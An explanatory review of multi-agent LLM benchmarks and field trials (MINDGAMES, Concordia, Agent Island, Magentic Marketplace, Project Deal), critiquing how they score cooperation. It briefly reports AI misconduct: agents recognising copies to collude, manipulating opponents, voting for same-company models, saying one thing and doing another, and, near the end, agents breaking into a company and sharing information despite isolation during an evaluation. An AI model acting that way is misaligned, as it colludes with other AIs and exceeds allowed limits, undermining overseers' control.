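| Game | What a player can't see | What happens after an invalid move | Games with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The others' current choices | The software enters "cooperate" | 0% of 1,012 |
| Colonel Blotto | The opponent's current allocation | One retry, then the game ends | 8.5% of 1,491 |
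| Codenames | For the guesser, which words belong to which team | The game ends at once | 38.6% of 879 |
| Secret Mafia | The other players' roles | Correction or a retry; a repeated error can end the game | 50.3% of 882 |

Errors distorted the Secret Mafia ranking because agents gained when their opponents made errors. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. The second- and third-placed agents also had more than 40% of their games end this way. The top agents' games that stopped early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with an expected 8 to 12, which left little time to deceive anyone or detect a lie.

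The overall error rate probably understates the problem in that division. Of the 882 games, 438 had no errors, but each of the top three small-model agents played in only one such game. Unless the two counts are based on different definitions of an error, those three agents were absent from nearly all the error-free games.

*MINDGAMES* concludes that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects which agents survived their opponents' errors. That doesn't explain the order of the top three, since the third-placed agent made no errors. But each of the three had only one error-free game, which is too few to tell which is best at deception or at finding the deceivers.

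The prisoner's dilemma has an error rate of zero partly because the software replaces every invalid move with cooperation. An agent that sends unreadable answers therefore looks perfectly cooperative, and opponents can gain by defecting against it. Invalid moves don't stop play, so some recorded choices may be unintentional even when no errors are recorded.

### Hidden information or complicated rules?

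The two games with the most errors hide roles or the ownership of words, but the errors suggest that hidden information was not the cause. In Codenames, every recorded error was an illegal clue given by the spymaster, who sees the whole board and so has more information than the other players.

In Secret Mafia, 45 errors were attempts to protect players who had already left the game, a fact available to every player. The other 399 were invalid moves, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to agents losing track of the game. In Blotto, most errors were badly formatted answers, and a few broke the troop limit. Blotto hides the opponent's current move, as the prisoner's dilemma does, but its errors had little to do with that hidden information.

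Complicated rules and long games therefore explain the errors better than hidden information does. These causes are hard to separate completely, though, because secret roles also complicate the rules. For example, a detective and a doctor can take different actions at night, and each has to remember its own. The organisers could test this by running Secret Mafia with all the roles visible. If agents still made as many invalid moves, hiding the roles couldn't be the main cause.

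The organisers released a set of frozen opponents that had high ratings and relatively few errors. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and its report lists its rating, its own errors and its opponents' errors. Keeping the opponents fixed should make scores easier to compare over time, but it loses some of the benefit of a live tournament because later teams can train their agents against them.

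### The Concordia Contest

An earlier competition, at NeurIPS 2024, was designed to test cooperation with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The competition used Concordia, a text simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a "game master" decides what happens.

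Twenty-five teams submitted final agents. Every agent had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, so teams competed only on the scaffold around it. The agents acted in five kinds of situation:

- Haggling over the price of fruit.
- Choosing a pub with friends who prefer different ones.
- Deciding whether to join a strike.
- Negotiating an alliance between two villages.
- Playing social dilemmas and similar games on a reality show.

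Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents with new partners on 14 unseen scenarios. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent joined a group in which most players followed another strategy, so it had to adapt to the other players' habits. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating with each other without letting the minority exploit them.

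When the game includes many copies of an agent, the agent can also take a shortcut by recognising them. Two teams built agents that tried to identify copies or likely colluders. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26 entries, including a baseline.

### How the contest scored cooperation

Smith and colleagues define the score in their formal design as the proportion of players who choose jointly cooperative strategies, but in the appendix they rank agents by their individual returns, which a language model assigned based on what happened in the scenario.

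The two measures agree if an agent can earn high returns only by cooperating, and the organisers designed most of the scenarios to work this way. But the test scenarios also included partners that an agent could exploit to raise its own returns, as in Melting Pot. One team described its entry as manipulating its opponents' reasoning, so at least some competitors were looking for such advantages.

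The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in a scenario, to 1, the highest. This doesn't mean that agents cooperated 43% of the time. If the scale measured individual payoffs in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperated would each score only 0.67, and only a player who defected against a cooperator would score 1.

Comparing the submitted agents with the baseline agent avoids some of this difficulty, since they all faced the same scenarios. Only five submitted agents did significantly better than the baseline, and most did about as well or worse.

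### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each kind of situation with the abilities it should require. Labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour were each associated with an expected score 10 to 20 percentage points lower. Discouraging antisocial behaviour means recognising and punishing players who don't cooperate.

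The labels can't fully separate these abilities, because there were eight labels and only five kinds of situation.

| Situation | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Haggling | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| Villages | Negotiation, persuasion |
| Reality show | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |

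Every situation except haggling has the persuasion label, so an apparent weakness at persuasion may just mean that haggling was easier than the other situations, perhaps because it involves fewer players and a single number. Only the pub has the hidden-information label, and it's also the only situation labelled as needing coordination or knowledge of social networks, so the contest can't show which of the three made it difficult.

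Smith and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each agent's abilities. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates rely on the same labels, so they have the same problem.

The underlying model, Gemma, was another limitation. Teams reported that agents' statements often didn't match their actions, and that Gemma sometimes produced nothing useful. A larger model might fix many of these failures without having a stronger tendency to cooperate. The results are good evidence about what scaffolds could achieve with one small model in 2024, but weaker evidence about LLM agents in general.

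### When the best agents met

The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. The organisers ranked them with Elo, a rating system best known from chess.

| Agent | Rank in evaluation | Elo in evaluation | Elo in the final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 1476 |
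| Baseline | 16 | 1477 | 1459 |
| megamind | 1 | 1588 | 1433 |

The agent that had ranked first, megamind, finished last, behind a baseline that had ranked 16th. The team behind megamind had designed it to choose among several "expert" personalities depending on its opponents. This approach may have worked better against the organisers' background players than against other strong entries.

Part of this reversal could be noise. A 24-point Elo lead gives the stronger player only a 53% chance of winning, so the first and fourth agents were nearly equal before the final. The rating method matters too, since three methods based on voting theory put megamind fourth in the final instead of sixth. The top three were the same under all four methods. The winner looked for common ground with the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit.

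### Votes between models from the same company

Tournament scores can also depend on who else is playing because some agents favour others. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) measured this in a game based on the television programme *Survivor*. Seven LLM agents talk in private, give speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. The experiment covered 999 games and 49 models.

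Each model i receives a skill estimate λᵢ, and its probability of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

P(i wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

GPT-5.5 had the highest skill estimate, at 5.64. Against six opponents, each with a skill of 1, it would win about 48% of the time (5.64/11.64). The next two models, also from OpenAI, had estimates of 3.10 and 2.86.

This formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who its opponents are. To test for favouritism, Murphy looked at games in which the finalists came from different companies. Agents were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist whose model came from the same company as their own (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The calculation adjusts for some companies' finalists being more popular with everyone.

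The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. It was 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but none of these three effects was statistically significant on its own. The Google estimate is larger than the average across all companies, so it fell short of significance mostly because there was too little data.

The players had anonymous names, so a voter couldn't look up which company had made a finalist, but it may have unintentionally favoured a familiar style. Models from one company may also have similar standards for good play, or form alliances more easily earlier in the game. An experimenter could test the effect of style by rewriting the final speeches in a neutral style before the vote. If voters no longer favoured finalists from their own company, style was probably responsible.

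The bias can change results, but it's unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lead. In an evenly matched final, one voter decides the result when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. Replacing one neutral voter with an OpenAI voter would therefore raise an OpenAI finalist's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points (0.157 × 0.375). Several such voters would have a larger effect, and models with similar ratings could swap places in the rankings.

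Murphy acknowledges that the bias casts doubt on the scoring method. The rating also counts only wins, so an agent that keeps all its promises and finishes second gets the same credit as the first agent eliminated. *Agent Island* is better evidence of how well agents win votes than of how well they cooperate.

### A simulated marketplace

In the tournaments, the game set each agent's goal. An agent that shops or sells for somebody has to pursue that person's preferences instead, and the other side can't see them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of this situation that Microsoft researchers built.

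Some agents act for artificial customers and others for artificial businesses, such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer's agent doesn't initially know which businesses can meet its request or what they charge, and the businesses' agents don't know the customer's budget or preferences. Agents can search for businesses, exchange messages, propose orders and pay, so they have to find a suitable match and agree on terms.

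The frontier models of 2025 came close to the best possible welfare, but only when the search system was ideal. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

This bias hurts customers who would have preferred a slower business, and good businesses whose agents take longer to reply. Both can happen even if every agent is honest and cooperative. A benchmark that ranked the businesses' agents by sales could therefore measure their speed. An experimenter could check this by delivering all the offers at the same moment in random order.

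Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, so the near-optimal result under ideal search doesn't contradict it. When several businesses compete for a customer, one that asks for too much can lose the sale to another. Competition can therefore reduce the loss from private information even if every agent is self-interested.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a field trial with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, and at what prices. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and bargained on the company's messaging platform for a week, without consulting the people they represented.

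The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees didn't know which version was real until they had answered a survey about all four.

In the real market, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair, and they were broadly satisfied. This is good evidence that agents can make acceptable deals for people with private preferences, at least among colleagues who volunteered and had little reason to cheat one another.

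The comparison between models comes mainly from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. In those markets, people represented by Opus agents completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku agents. In a comparison of sales of the same item across all four markets, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

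People with the weaker agent therefore lost, but they didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

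A better price for one side isn't evidence of better cooperation, since the other side loses the same amount. The additional deals are more promising evidence, but Opus agents may have made some of them by reaching an item before a Haiku agent did. To measure the total benefit, the researchers could use the interviews to compare what each item was worth to its buyer and its seller.

People's instructions mattered less than the model. Some asked their agents to bargain hard, while others wanted to be nice to their colleagues. After Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices, neither aggressive sellers nor aggressive buyers got significantly better prices. Instructions might matter more in a more adversarial market.

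One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agent apparently had no information about the first snowboard. The purchase would have been a mistake even if both agents in the deal were honest and skilled. Most benchmarks can't detect this kind of failure because their prompts give an agent its complete goal.

### Predicting behaviour in use

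None of these tournaments or trials showed that a benchmark score predicts how an agent will behave in ordinary use. Scores on one set of tests did not even reliably predict scores on another. Several Concordia teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, a gap that Smith and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting.

Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both a tournament and a field trial. *Agent Island* gives Opus a skill estimate of 1.64 and Haiku 0.71, and Opus also got better deals in Project Deal. But almost any test of general ability would rank Opus above Haiku, so this small agreement doesn't show that *Agent Island* measures anything specific to dealing with other agents. The trial also took place before the *Agent Island* results came out.

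Deployed agents may also face situations that a benchmark's rules exclude. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into an AI company during an evaluation. It found that supposedly isolated agents had shared information on a large scale. A benchmark that fixes which agents can communicate can't measure what they do when that restriction fails.

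A convincing test would compare several models with similar general ability but different cooperation scores. Researchers would publish their predictions, then assign the models at random, as in Project Deal, to act for people with private preferences. If the cooperation scores predicted the results better than general ability did, the scores would be useful outside the benchmark. Researchers would have to measure the results from the deals rather than from people's satisfaction, because people might not notice a loss, as Haiku's users didn't.
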